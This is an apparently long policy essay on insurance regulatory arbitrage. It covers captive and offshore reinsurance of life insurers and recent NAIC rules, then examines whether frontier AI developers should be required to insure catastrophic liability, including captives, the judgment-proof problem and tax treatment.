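Koijen and Yogo illustrate the accounting with a small example. An insurer that owns $10 of bonds sells life policies for $100. Ordinary accounting would require a reserve of $90, but rule XXX requires $110. The insurer has $110 in assets and $110 in liabilities, so its capital has fallen from $10 to zero. It then pays its captive $100 to take over the policies. The captive puts $90 of bonds in a trust, gets a bank's letter of credit for the other $20 of the required $110, and records a reserve of $90. The insurer's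 capital returns to $10, and the captive has $10 in cash left, which it can pay to the parent company as a dividend.

Before the deal, the group had to back the policies with $110 of assets. Afterwards, it backs them with $90 of bonds and a bank's promise. If $90 is a good estimate of the claims, policyholders have lost very little. If claims reach $110, policyholders depend on the bank and on whatever the parent has promised the bank in return.

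#### The model

The model in *Shadow Insurance* has one insurer and one captive under common ownership. The insurer must hold a fraction ρ on top of the expected cost of its policies, and the captive must hold a smaller fraction. The group loses something whenever capital runs low in either company, for example because regulators are more likely to intervene. The value to the insurer of one more dollar of capital is c. Rearranged slightly, the cost of selling one more policy is:

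**cost of a policy = V × (1 + ρ × c / (1 + c))**

V is the policy's expected claims, discounted for interest. If V is $100, ρ is 20% and c is 0.5, the policy costs the insurer $106.67. Reinsurance leaves the insurer with more spare capital, so c falls. If c fell to 0.25, the policy would cost the insurer $104, and it could charge less.

If the insurer must hold capital equal to 20% of liabilities and the captive only 5%, moving $100 of liabilities to the captive frees $20 of capital in the insurer and uses $5 in the captive. The group keeps moving liabilities until capital in the captive is so scarce that the last $5 used there is worth as much as the $20 freed. The model also predicts that default becomes more likely, because as prices fall and the group sells more policies, each sale brings in less new capital than the strict rules would have required.

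#### What the data showed

Koijen and Yogo collected data on American life insurers' reinsurance agreements from regulatory filings for 2002 to 2012. They called a reinsurer a "shadow" reinsurer if it belonged to the cedent's group and had neither a licence in the cedent's state nor a rating from AM Best. Liabilities ceded to shadow reinsurers grew from $11 billion to $364 billion over the period. By 2012, the insurers that used them sold about half of all American life insurance and annuities, and ceded to them 25 cents of every dollar insured, up from 2 cents in 2002.

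At MetLife, the largest group, the main New York insurer had ceded a net $39.1 billion, nearly three times its own capital. A captive in Barbados had taken on $28.4 billion. The group as a whole had ceded only $5.7 billion to outside companies.

To estimate the effect on prices, the study combined the filings with quotes for ten-year life insurance for 30-year-old men. Without shadow insurance, the average company using it would have had 13.3% higher costs for each extra policy and would have charged 10.4% more. The industry would have sold $6.8 billion, or 7%, less life insurance a year. By these figures, customers received most of the saving. The estimate assumes that companies with captives did not also have lower costs for some reason missing from the data, which is a strong assumption because they were much larger than the rest.

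The effect on insurers' safety is harder to measure because most captives keep their accounts confidential. Koijen and Yogo assumed that captives had no capital of their own under the strict accounting rules, and that the ceded policies were as risky as those the insurers kept. On those assumptions, the average insurer that used captives was 3.5 times as likely to default within ten years as its published figures implied. The 2016 version of the paper put the industry's expected loss at $14.4 billion, or 26% of what the state guaranty funds could pay.

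The first assumption has some support. Six of the eight captives whose accounts Iowa published had negative capital under the strict rules, with a combined shortfall of $2.7 billion in 2014. New York's financial regulator examined captives' private accounts and found that some relied on letters of credit that their own parent company guaranteed, or only on the parent's promise. In a 2013 report, the regulator accused insurers of hiding financial weakness and endangering the wider financial system, as Harrington (2014) recounts in a paper on the website of the life insurers' trade association.

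But the shortfall in Iowa does not prove that those captives were unable to pay. The captive in the $110 example has $100 of its own assets, which leaves a $10 deficit against the strict reserve and a $10 surplus against the ordinary one. Which figure is right depends on whether the strict reserve was too high, which was the original dispute.

Koijen and Yogo estimated the 10.4% effect on prices by assuming that credit ratings already reflected the risk of captives, but estimated the rise in default risk by assuming that ratings did not. They reported larger price effects under the second assumption, so the 10.4% may understate the benefit if the default estimate is right. They concluded that they could not tell whether shadow insurance mainly offset inefficient rules or added to expected losses.

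### Bermuda and Cayman

Much of the recent growth is offshore. Bermuda's life reinsurers and other long-term insurers held $708 billion of reserves in 2022, more than 60% of it for American business, according to Larochelle and colleagues. The American part alone exceeds the $364 billion of shadow insurance in 2012, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the Bermuda total includes independent reinsurers. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC committee unanimously passes reinsurance asset-testing guideline* reports that the reserves American life insurers ceded to all destinations had nearly doubled from $710 billion in 2019.

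In July 2025 MetLife ceded $10 billion of liabilities to Chariot Re, a new Bermuda company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. Chariot Re started with just over $1 billion of capital. It is a sidecar, a reinsurer that an insurer sets up and owns jointly with outside investors. Unlike the captives in *Shadow Insurance*, a sidecar brings in new investors who bear part of the loss, so its savings do not come only from differences in rules.

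Cayman is smaller than Bermuda, but AM Best found that its market share rose in 2025 while Bermuda's fell, mainly because of new American sidecars (Shefchik, 2026, *Cayman gains ground on Bermuda in offshore life reinsurance*). Cayman appeals to reinsurers partly because they can propose the accounting and capital rules that best suit their business when they apply for a licence. Most use the American capital formula, which they can modify if the local regulator agrees. Bermuda instead requires its own system, which values liabilities at current market conditions and sets capital according to the risks a company runs.

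### What regulators did in 2025 and 2026

American regulators began by asking for information. "These are still US policyholders that we are trying to protect", a regulator named Andersen said in Insurance Business' *Life insurers face new NAIC rules on offshore reinsurance transparency*. In August 2025 the NAIC adopted Actuarial Guideline 55, which applies to large contracts that transfer investments as well as the risk of claims to a reinsurer. It covers deals made since 2016 if the credit from one reinsurer exceeds $5 billion, or if a smaller credit makes up a large enough share of the cedent's reserves. The lowest threshold is $100 million and 20% of reserves. The NAIC expected about 100 contracts to qualify.

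For each of these contracts, the cedent's actuary must project the income from the assets and the payments to policyholders under moderately bad conditions. One projection must start with assets no larger than the reserve left after the reinsurance. If those assets run out, the reserve is probably too low. The NAIC said it aimed to "enhance reserve adequacy requirements" (Araullo, 2025, *US life insurers brace for new NAIC tests on offshore reserves*). But the guideline does not automatically require an insurer to add money. Peter Gould, a retired annuity owner who followed the negotiations, called it "disclosure-only" and asked for firm limits.

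The disclosures led to a proposal for firmer rules. After reviewing the first reports, members of an NAIC committee described a "general belief" among regulators that "immediate action is needed", according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *NAIC Committee Proposes Reinsurance RBC and Reporting Changes* (2026). On August 14, 2026, the committee asked for a new capital charge on life business ceded outside the reciprocal jurisdictions, to cover the capital a cedent would need if it had to take the business back. The committee also wanted cedents to hold more capital against financially weaker reinsurers, and it prioritized both changes for the end of 2027.

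Such a charge would reduce the gain from the arbitrage. If it made the cedent of the $1 billion cover keep $60m of capital, the yearly saving would fall from $9.6m to $4.8m. The proposed charge is for life insurance, but regulators could use the same method for liability cover.

The new charge would apply to Cayman but not to Bermuda, which is a reciprocal jurisdiction. *Cayman reinsurers challenge NAIC over proposed capital rules* (Kent, 2026) reports that Cayman's reinsurers have urged the NAIC to reconsider. The head of Apollo, the investment firm that owns the annuity company Athene, has called Cayman's looser rules "a gaping hole in the US regulatory system" (Kent, 2026, *Regulatory arbitrage a ‘gaping hole’, warns Apollo CEO*). He has a commercial interest in the outcome, because Athene has reinsurance companies in Bermuda and competes with insurers that use Cayman.

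Bermuda has tightened its rules. Since 2024, its regulator has had to approve each new transfer of a block of life business in advance. In 2025, it added a procedure for explaining any difference between the total assets required under the cedent's rules and under Bermuda's. In January 2026, it stopped accepting ratings from the agency Egan-Jones in calculations of how much capital a reinsurer needs.

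British insurers have a similar practice, called funded reinsurance. An insurer takes over a company's pension promises for a lump sum, then pays a reinsurer, often offshore, to take on some of them and invest the money. British insurers took on about £50 billion of pensions in 2024. Mayer Brown cites estimates that 5% to 10% of such liabilities will go to reinsurers, which would be £2.5 billion to £5 billion in a year like 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the insurers, told them in 2024 to limit their exposure to each reinsurer and to plan for taking the business back. In 2025 it included the loss of a major funded reinsurance deal in its stress test of life insurers. Mayer Brown considers the market's future less certain since the regulator commented further that September.

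International supervisors have approached the problem through the Insurance Capital Standard, adopted in December 2024, which sets a capital requirement for an entire insurance group. As of May 2025, 60 groups were large and international enough to qualify. Under the standard, a group gains little by ceding to its own captive, because the liability stays on the group's combined balance sheet. It can still reduce its requirement by ceding to an independent reinsurer, if the contract really transfers risk. The standard has no legal force until national regulators adopt it, and American regulators prefer their own method, which starts from the requirements each company in the group already faces.

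### Whether the home rules are too cautious

Supporters of offshore reinsurance argue that strict home rules tie up money insurers could otherwise use, for example, to back new policies or lower prices. Their case is strongest on reserves, where the NAIC itself has largely replaced the formulas behind rule XXX, partly because they produced excessive reserves for some policies. Since 2020 insurers have had to base reserves for most new life policies on a wider range of evidence, including their own claims experience. States are now extending this approach to annuities, and Cayman's reinsurers told Larochelle and colleagues that the change could lead insurers to reconsider their use of reinsurance. If the home rule was too strict, correcting it gives insurers the same saving without reinsuring offshore.

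Some American rules have been lenient, though. Until this year, an insurer could sometimes hold less capital by buying every slice of a bundle of corporate loans than by owning the loans directly, even though the risk was the same. Baysinger and colleagues report that the NAIC adopted new charges, effective at the end of 2026, to prevent this. An insurer looking for lighter treatment will use the most lenient rule available, at home or abroad, so moving a risk is poor evidence that the rule it left was too strict.

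Critics object most to savings that policyholders cannot see. Someone who buys an annuity from an American insurer sees that company's name and rating, and has no contract with the reinsurer that holds much of the money. Koijen and Yogo point out that if rating agencies and customers already understood the captives, insurers would lose nothing by publishing the captives' accounts. The regulator that sets a captive's requirements also has a weak incentive to be strict, because its jurisdiction gains jobs and fees while policyholders and guaranty funds elsewhere bear the losses if the captive fails. Bermuda has more reason to be careful than most, because American and European regulators could withdraw its recognised status.

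Bermuda's industry association replies that the island's reinsurers are well capitalised, and that its total requirements are comparable to Europe's even where individual rules differ. In 2022, investment-grade bonds and similar securities made up 77.3% of the investments of Bermuda's long-term insurers, and 9.3% had no rating. These averages are reassuring about the sector, but an individual company could still be weak. The regulator has begun to publish information on life reinsurers' assets and liabilities (Kent, 2026, *BMA steps up life-sector transparency*), which should make the association's claim easier to check.

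On the available evidence, lower reserves often save money with little harm to policyholders, at least where the formula plainly required too much. Lower capital needs more justification, because capital is meant for the years when the best estimate is wrong. A reinsurer can justify holding less capital by showing that it has more unrelated risks or better security, but not just by having a different regulator.

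Life insurers can at least test a reserve against decades of mortality records. In the AI example, the reinsurer halved its reserve by assuming a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss instead of 2%, and there is no comparable record of AI losses to show which estimate is closer to the true risk.

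## Why AI developers have no required capital to release

The cedent in the last example saved money by passing on its risk because its regulator required it to hold $300m of capital. No regulator requires a frontier developer to hold capital against the same loss. A developer that buys cover has no capital requirement to reduce, so the premium adds to its costs. This is the most important difference between a developer buying cover and an insurer buying reinsurance.

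### What AI laws require instead

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act do not require developers to hold capital or liability insurance against harm from their models. Descriptions of Illinois's SB 315 do not mention such a requirement either. These laws mostly require developers to manage risks and disclose information about them.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. A developer must therefore explain how it handles the risk of a $1 billion loss, the size used in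 the worked example, but does not have to hold any capital to cover it.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It places similar duties on developers above the same revenue threshold but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect at the same time, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. It requires insurance only from the outside bodies that certify high-risk AI systems.

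Regulators can fine developers that break these rules, but the money goes to the government, not to victims. Other industries face stricter financial rules. An American haulage firm with a single heavy lorry must normally prove it has $750,000 of liability cover before it can carry other people's goods across state lines.

Disclosure may still help an insurance market develop. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, calls SB 53 a step in the right direction because mandatory incident reporting makes it harder for companies and their insurers to hide evidence. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price and sell AI cover.

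### What it costs a developer to keep the risk

For a developer rich enough to pay, keeping the risk in the worked example, a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss, costs an average of $10m a year. The developer avoids the $80m capital charge because it can spend the $1 billion on computing power and find the money for damages later if a court orders it to pay.

A developer with only $300m in assets can lose no more than $300m, so its expected cost is $3m a year. Its victims would bear the other $700m, an expected loss of $7m a year.

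Suppose a specialist insurer offers the full cover for $30m, which it can do only by pooling several risks. That price is three times what the rich developer expects to lose by keeping the risk and ten times what the poorer one expects to lose, so neither would buy the cover on cost alone.

| Rule and choice | Developer's expected yearly cost | Victims' expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement, rich developer keeps the risk | $10m | $0 |
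| No requirement, developer with $300m keeps the risk | $3m | $7m |
| Either developer buys the specialist's cover | $30m | $0 |
| Law requires $1 billion of security, developer funds it | $90m | $0 |

Companies do buy insurance for other reasons. Business customers often require proof of cover, and insurers may be better at handling claims. A sudden loss can also do further damage. If a $1 billion bill forced the rich developer to abandon projects worth another $2 billion to its shareholders, avoiding a 1% chance of that would be worth $20m a year, which is the gap between $10m and $30m. But a company with Anthropic's $131.9 billion in cash and investments is unlikely to abandon many projects over a $1 billion bill.

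The last row of the table shows how a law could change the decision. If every developer had to keep $1 billion in a dedicated fund, self-funding would cost $80m for the capital plus $10m for the expected loss. The specialist would then save the developer $60m a year, for much the same reason that a reinsurer saves a cedent money.

This saving depends on what the law accepts as security. If a bank would guarantee the $1 billion for a fee of 1% a year, the rich developer would pay $10m for the guarantee and $10m in expected losses, and the specialist would again be too expensive. American hazardous-waste rules even let a company meet its liability requirement by passing a test of its own finances. A similar rule for AI would cost the richest developers almost nothing. It would mainly affect developers that could not pay, since no bank would guarantee $1 billion for a company worth $300m for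 a 1% fee.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Such a company has too little reason to be careful, because it ignores the harm it could never pay for. It is also too willing to take up dangerous activities and has less reason to buy liability insurance.

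Suppose a testing programme costs $2m a year and cuts the chance of the $1 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%, preventing $5m of expected harm. The rich developer pays for the programme because it saves the full $5m in expected damages. The developer with $300m saves only $1.5m, so it does better financially by skipping the programme, even though everyone together would be $3m better off with it.

The poorer developer would not insure for the same reason. Of the $10m the specialist expects to pay in claims, $7m would go to victims whom the developer would never have paid. Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay for that $7m in its premium. If the insurer can see whether the developer runs the testing programme, and cuts the premium by $5m if so, the developer gains by running it.

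If a company goes bankrupt, victims cannot collect the money it has already spent on safety, so a company at risk of bankruptcy bears less than the full cost of its precautions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, discusses this effect and follows Shavell in giving it little weight for rare disasters. In the example, the developer goes bankrupt in at most 1% of years, so the effect reduces the expected cost of the $2m programme by no more than about $20,000.

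Evidence from other industries suggests that the problem is real. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers put up financial security. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, most of them small and many with poor environmental records, and pollution fell sharply. The largest producers did not cut their output. Trout also cites a 1990 study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who found signs that large firms had moved hazardous work into small companies with few assets. A wealthy AI developer could try the same with its riskiest models, although courts sometimes make the parent company pay.

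The law professor Gabriel Weil has applied the theory to AI and treats judgment-proofness as a central reason to require insurance. According to Trout, Weil would have the insurance pay only after the developer had lost all its own assets. The developer with $300m would therefore insure the next $700m of losses, which its victims would otherwise bear, at an expected cost of $7m. Its own $300m would stay at risk, so it would keep its existing reason to be careful. Weil has also proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, because a developer might not survive to pay for an actual catastrophe.

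Insurance cannot replace legal liability, though. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that premiums stop tracking risk if courts do not hold developers responsible for harm. If victims of the $1 billion loss won only one case in five, the insurer would expect to pay $2m a year instead of $10m. It would lower its premium to match and have no financial reason to prevent the other $8m of expected harm.

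### Can the largest developers pay $20 billion?

In December 2025, Trout asked whether each of the main developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability. He chose this figure as roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company, not as an estimate of how much harm AI could do. The largest single policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, had limits in the low billions, and some companies held several.

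He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but that start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He considered Anthropic a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money, but he put its yearly revenue at only about $2 billion and its value at about $60 billion. OpenAI was worth $300 billion but was losing billions a year, and he was unsure whether its investors would rescue it or try to get out.

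He judged Elon Musk's xAI considerably safer, partly because Musk was the world's richest man. But shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's debts, so Musk's fortune would help victims only if he chose to put more of it into the company.

These figures are now badly out of date. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo, and Ortutay reports that its November share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion. A $20 billion judgment would take about 15% of the cash and investments Anthropic held at the end of September. Suppose it added the proceeds of the share sale and paid the judgment, its $6.2 billion of debt and the $70 billion of computing commitments due within a year. It would still have about $115 billion, before counting revenue or other spending.

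Anthropic's reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year does not necessarily mean that it is close to insolvency. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors could convert into shares. The company's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same period.

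xAI has become part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Ortutay puts SpaceX's value at about $1.9 trillion. The group could almost certainly find $20 billion, though whether a court could make the parent company pay would depend on which part of the group caused the harm. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, so its position is less certain. Trout's doubts probably still apply to much smaller developers.

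A developer that passes the test today could fail it later. Williams warns that Anthropic could struggle to meet its computing commitments if demand for its products levels off. A serious AI accident could drive away customers and investors just as the damages fell due. Suppose a developer collapsed with $100 billion in assets and $400 billion in debts, including $20 billion owed to accident victims. If all its creditors ranked equally, the victims would receive a quarter of what they were owed, or $5 billion.

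Losses could also be much larger than $20 billion. Trout's 2026 article puts the cost of the NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion, the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 at tens of billions, and the coronavirus pandemic at about $16 trillion for the United States alone. An AI-enabled pandemic on that scale would bankrupt any developer and its insurers.

Insurance can therefore solve the judgment-proof problem only for losses larger than the developer's assets but small enough for insurers to cover. For a developer with $300 million in assets, those are losses between $300 million and perhaps $20 billion. For Anthropic, no losses currently meet both conditions, because the company can pay more than insurers would.

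Trout reached a similar conclusion even with the older figures, which surprised him because he had argued that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem. He now puts more weight on other pressures. Developers are racing for a market they expect to be enormous, their competitors benefit from any safety research they pay for, and young companies tend to underestimate rare disasters. He doubts that Musk or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. If he is right, the best reason to require the largest developers to carry insurance is to give an outside company a financial interest in their safety, and a mandate should be designed for that purpose.

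### What a mandate would have to specify

Trout compares two designs for an insurance mandate. One requires many companies to buy modest cover, and the other requires a few frontier developers to buy large amounts of catastrophe cover.

| Choice | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses using AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small product failures | Named catastrophic risks |
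| Limit | About $100m | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Widely allowed | None for attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and similar threats |
| Insurer | Any, including the developer's captive | Rated A or better by AM Best, and not a captive |

Insurers could fairly easily supply the cover required by the broad version of the mandate. Trout expects several to compete to sell it, partly to collect data on claims. But they would exclude catastrophes if they could, and would have little reason to study any one customer's risks closely. The mandate would mostly reorganise cover for small losses that companies can already insure or afford.

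The narrow version would cover losses that are mostly uninsured today. It would also give an insurer a reason to hire experts, because a mistake about one developer could cost it $2 billion. The rating requirement is meant to stop weak insurers from winning business with low prices and then failing when a claim arrives.

Developers would struggle to find anyone to sell them the cover. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer limits of a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail much above $500m. If the same rates applied to the $1 billion example, the premium would be $60m to $100m, far above the specialist's $30m and close to the $90m cost of self-funding. Insurers' unwillingness explains the shortage more than a lack of money does, since Trout puts the capital of American property and liability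 insurers at about $1.1 trillion.

A mandate that nobody could satisfy would stop frontier development. Trout considers that a bad outcome and proposes that developers form a mutual, or that the government require insurers to provide the cover jointly. He thinks the main developers could afford the high premiums. A $2bn limit at a 10% premium rate would cost $200m a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. A developer with $300m in assets could not pay that for long, and a uniform limit might drive it out of business, as the Texas rule did to some small oil producers. Trout suggests that the required limit could rise with the scale of a developer's activities.

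A lawmaker could also require developers to hold assets instead of insurance. Trout reports that economists disagree about which works better. In some models, an asset requirement works better when a company can mainly affect the probability of an accident, and insurance works better when it can mainly affect the accident's size. Frontier developers can affect both, for example by testing a model before release and keeping the ability to shut it down quickly afterwards.

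### Whether captives should count

Many large companies would prefer to meet a mandate with a captive. Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel ‘Explosive’ Growth*, reports that more than 6,000 captives worldwide write about $240 billion of premiums a year, nearly a fifth more than two years ago. The broker Marsh expects their use for AI data centres to grow rapidly. That business mainly covers buildings and equipment rather than harm done by models, but it would give technology companies insurers they could use for other purposes.

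AM Best estimates that the roughly 150 American captives it rates saved more than $8 billion over five years, or about $11m per captive per year. A captive has lower overheads than an outside insurer because regulators require fewer filings about its prices and policy wording. Its owner avoids paying another company's profit margin and keeps any premiums left after claims. A captive can also write cover that nobody else sells.

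Confidentiality matters more to AI developers than to most companies. An outside insurer would want to see test results, security weaknesses and perhaps plans for unreleased models, and a developer may fear that these will leak. With a captive, the information can stay within the group.

A captive can also buy reinsurance directly, perhaps keeping the first $200m of the $1 billion cover and passing on the remaining $800m. Unlike the developer, the captive would have a capital requirement that reinsurance could reduce, though the requirement might be as small as it was for some of Vermont's life insurance captives.

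Trout would not let developers meet an insurance mandate with a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner. His main objection is that a captive's managers answer to the developer. If the developer is overconfident or rushing to beat a competitor, its captive is unlikely to refuse cover or demand safer behaviour. A captive can also tolerate a downgrade of its financial rating, because it doesn't need a good rating to attract customers as an ordinary insurer does. Trout adds that if the richest companies insured themselves, smaller developers would be left with few insurers and very high prices.

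Trout has a commercial interest in barring captives, because a ban would push developers towards outside insurers, and his employer helps such insurers price AI risk. He says he finished the research before joining the company and that the company did not fund it. Brokers who promote captives have the opposite interest, since many earn fees for setting up and managing them.

Much of the dispute depends on the purpose of the mandate. A captive whose money its parent cannot take back can be enough if lawmakers only want victims to be paid, but a captive that keeps all the risk is a poor choice if they want an independent check on developers. Lawmakers could accept captives but require an independent, highly rated reinsurer to carry most of the limit. The developer would keep some of the savings but would have to show its safety records to the reinsurer, which would have its own money at stake.

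## How tax differences change the cost of holding a loss

The worked example has so far left out tax. An insurer owes tax on its profit, including what it earns by investing the capital behind its policies, and a reinsurer may owe less on the same business. The difference can come from when each company may deduct losses, how governments tax the income on its capital, and the country where it books its profit.

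### Why equity costs more inside an insurer

Suppose investors own $1 billion of bonds that pay 4%, or $40m a year, and owe only personal tax on that income. If they give the bonds to an American insurer as capital, the insurer first pays 21% corporate tax on the $40m, or $8.4m. The investors then owe personal tax on whatever the insurer passes on to them. They will accept this double tax only if policyholders make up the difference. The extra premium is taxable too, so the insurer has to charge more than $8.4m:

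**extra premium = investment income × tax rate ÷ (1 − tax rate)**

On $40m of income, the extra charge is $10.6m a year, more than the $10m expected loss on the $1 billion cover. A specialist that pooled several risks and needed only $200m of capital for the cover would have to charge only $2.1m extra.

Tax raises the cost of catastrophe cover most because this cover needs so much capital for each dollar of expected claims. *Capital, corporate income taxes, and catastrophe insurance* (Harrington and Niehaus, 2003) used a model of American catastrophe losses to estimate the effect. It found that tax on equity alone substantially raised the cost of catastrophe reinsurance, even after allowing for tax-exempt bonds, relief for losses and personal taxes.

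The size of the penalty depends on what the insurer owns and who invests in it. Niehaus (2019), in *Personal Taxes, Cost of Insurer Equity Capital*, compared insurers with hedge funds that hold the same assets. A hedge fund pays no corporate tax, but its American investors pay up to 37% on interest and 20% on dividends and long-term gains. An insurer's long-term shareholders pay 20% on everything they receive. On Niehaus's assumptions, a top-rate American investor keeps these amounts from a $100 return:

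| Source of the $100 | Hedge fund | American insurer | Insurer paying no corporate tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | $63.00 | $63.20 | $80.00 |
| Dividends | $80.00 | $71.60 | $80.00 |
| Long-term gains | $80.00 | $63.20 | $80.00 |

The double tax on interest disappears for this investor, which matters because insurers mostly own bonds. A pension fund that pays no personal tax would still lose the full 21% to corporate tax.

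The last column of the table helps explain why some hedge funds set up reinsurers in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands. For a fund earning 8% a year, all from interest or short-term gains, doing so could add 1.36 percentage points to investors' after-tax return. The benefit applied to every dollar of assets, so these reinsurers had a reason to hold a lot of investments and sell few policies. At Greenlight Re, a Cayman reinsurer with investments run by a hedge fund manager, insurance liabilities were less than 20% of assets every year from 2007 to 2017.

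A 2017 American tax law limited the practice. A foreign insurer now keeps the favourable treatment only if its liabilities for claims exceed 25% of its assets, or 10% if it can show that it is mainly an insurance business. Greenlight's ratio rose sharply to 43% in 2018. A specialist in AI liability would probably fail both tests, since its expected claims in the example are $10m, only 5% of its $200m of capital. Its American investors would then generally owe tax on its investment income each year, as they would with a hedge fund.

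### When a loss becomes deductible

A developer can normally deduct an insurance premium when it falls due, but not money it sets aside for its own future liabilities. *Rev. Rul. 69-512* (1969), a ruling by the IRS, the American tax authority, concerned a business that could not get fire insurance for its flimsy wooden buildings and saved part of its income to cover fires instead. The IRS refused to let it deduct those savings. A developer that cannot find liability cover is in much the same position.

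The developer can still deduct damages when it pays them. In the example, it has a 1% chance each year of deducting $1 billion, which on average is worth as much as deducting $10 million every year. The part of the premium that covers expected losses therefore brings no lasting tax advantage, as long as the developer has enough profit to use such a large deduction. The developer can also deduct the rest of the premium, but the insurer pays tax on the profit included in it. If both companies pay tax at 21%, the deduction and the tax cancel out.

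A developer without taxable profits does worse by insuring. Deducting the premium saves it nothing until it becomes profitable, while the insurer owes tax straight away. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so it may be in this position.

Insurers have a tax advantage once an incident has happened. Suppose a $1 billion claim takes five years to settle. An insurer can deduct the claim's discounted value immediately, about $822m at 4% interest, and the other $178m over the five years. A developer generally can't deduct the claim until it pays. Deducting earlier is worth about $33m to the insurer, but with a 1% yearly chance of an incident, that averages only $0.3m a year.

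American insurers cannot deduct reserves for catastrophes that have not yet happened. *Tax Deductions for Catastrophic Risk Insurance Reserves* (Brumbaugh and King 2005), a report for Congress, explains that the deduction covers estimated losses on events that have already occurred, including losses nobody has reported yet. Insurers in Europe, Japan and Puerto Rico have long had catastrophe reserves with better tax treatment. Bills in 2004 and 2005 would have introduced similar treatment in the United States, but neither became law, and there is no sign that Congress has changed the rule since.

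Taxing the money an insurer should save for future claims matters a great deal when the loss occurs once a century. Suppose the specialist charges $30m for the $1 billion cover, spends $4m on expenses and earns 4% on its $200m of capital. In a year without a claim, its taxable profit is $34m, including the $10m it should save for future claims. It pays $7.1m in tax, although tax on its average profit of $24m would be $5.0m.

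The specialist recovers the extra $2.1m only if it has other profits to set against the loss when it comes. American property and liability insurers can set a loss against profits from the previous two years and the next 20, but a bankrupt insurer has no later profits.

Milidonis and Grace (2008), in *Tax-Deductible Pre-Event Catastrophe Loss Reserves*, applied Harrington and Niehaus's model to Florida, using insured losses from 1990 to 2004. For a $1 billion layer of cover starting at $1 billion of losses, tax added 13% to the price at a 15% tax rate, 23% at a 25% rate and 35% at a 35% rate. By the formula above, tax on the income from the insurer's capital explains only about $12m of the $56m mark-up at the 25% rate. Most of the rest arises because the insurer pays tax on its premiums in good years but gets no tax relief when a huge loss bankrupts it. A small insurer specialising in AI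 liability would face the same problem.

### What makes a captive's policy insurance

A developer may be able to turn its non-deductible savings into deductible premiums by paying them to a captive. The premiums are deductible only if the contract shifts a real risk of loss to the captive and the captive spreads that risk "over many independent risks", as the IRS puts it. The risk must also be an insurance risk, such as a lawsuit after an accident, rather than an ordinary business risk, such as a new model selling badly.

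The IRS's *Determination Letter 201712013* (2017) shows how a captive's policies can fail to count as insurance. Only one of the policies the IRS reviewed from a foreign captive covered an insurance risk. The others covered business or investment risks, or were too vague. Most of the premiums came from a small group of affiliated businesses, so the IRS treated the arrangement largely as self-insurance.

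In 2002 the IRS accepted two designs for captives. In one, the captive earned more than half of its premiums from unrelated customers. In the other, it insured 12 of its parent's subsidiaries, none of which had more than 15% of the total risk. A frontier developer with one main business would struggle to copy the second design. Courts have sometimes been more lenient, counting separate risks, such as individual shops and vehicles, rather than policyholders. But a single flaw in a model may affect thousands of customers, so a developer may not have many independent risks to count.

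The problem can extend to outside insurers. In 2005 the IRS ruled that a contract with an unrelated company was not insurance because that company had no other customers. A specialist insurer would therefore need several developers as customers for their premiums to be safely deductible.

### Limits on booking profit abroad

Reinsurance is an easy way to move profit between countries, because the cedent deducts the premium in one and the reinsurer reports it as income in the other. HMRC's *Reinsurance and other forms of risk transfer*, a British tax manual, warns inspectors about this use of reinsurance and about contracts that are really loans or deposits. American tax rules don't treat a contract as reinsurance if it transfers too little risk. Four taxes now limit how much a company can save by moving genuine insurance abroad.

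The oldest of these tax differences is a U.S. excise tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers. The rate is 4% for liability and other casualty insurance and 1% for reinsurance, according to KPMG (2022), and the March 2026 version of *26 U.S.C. § 4371* still lists the 4% rate. The tax applies to the whole premium, so it doesn't depend on the insurer's profit. Some tax treaties waive it, but the treaty with Bermuda no longer does.

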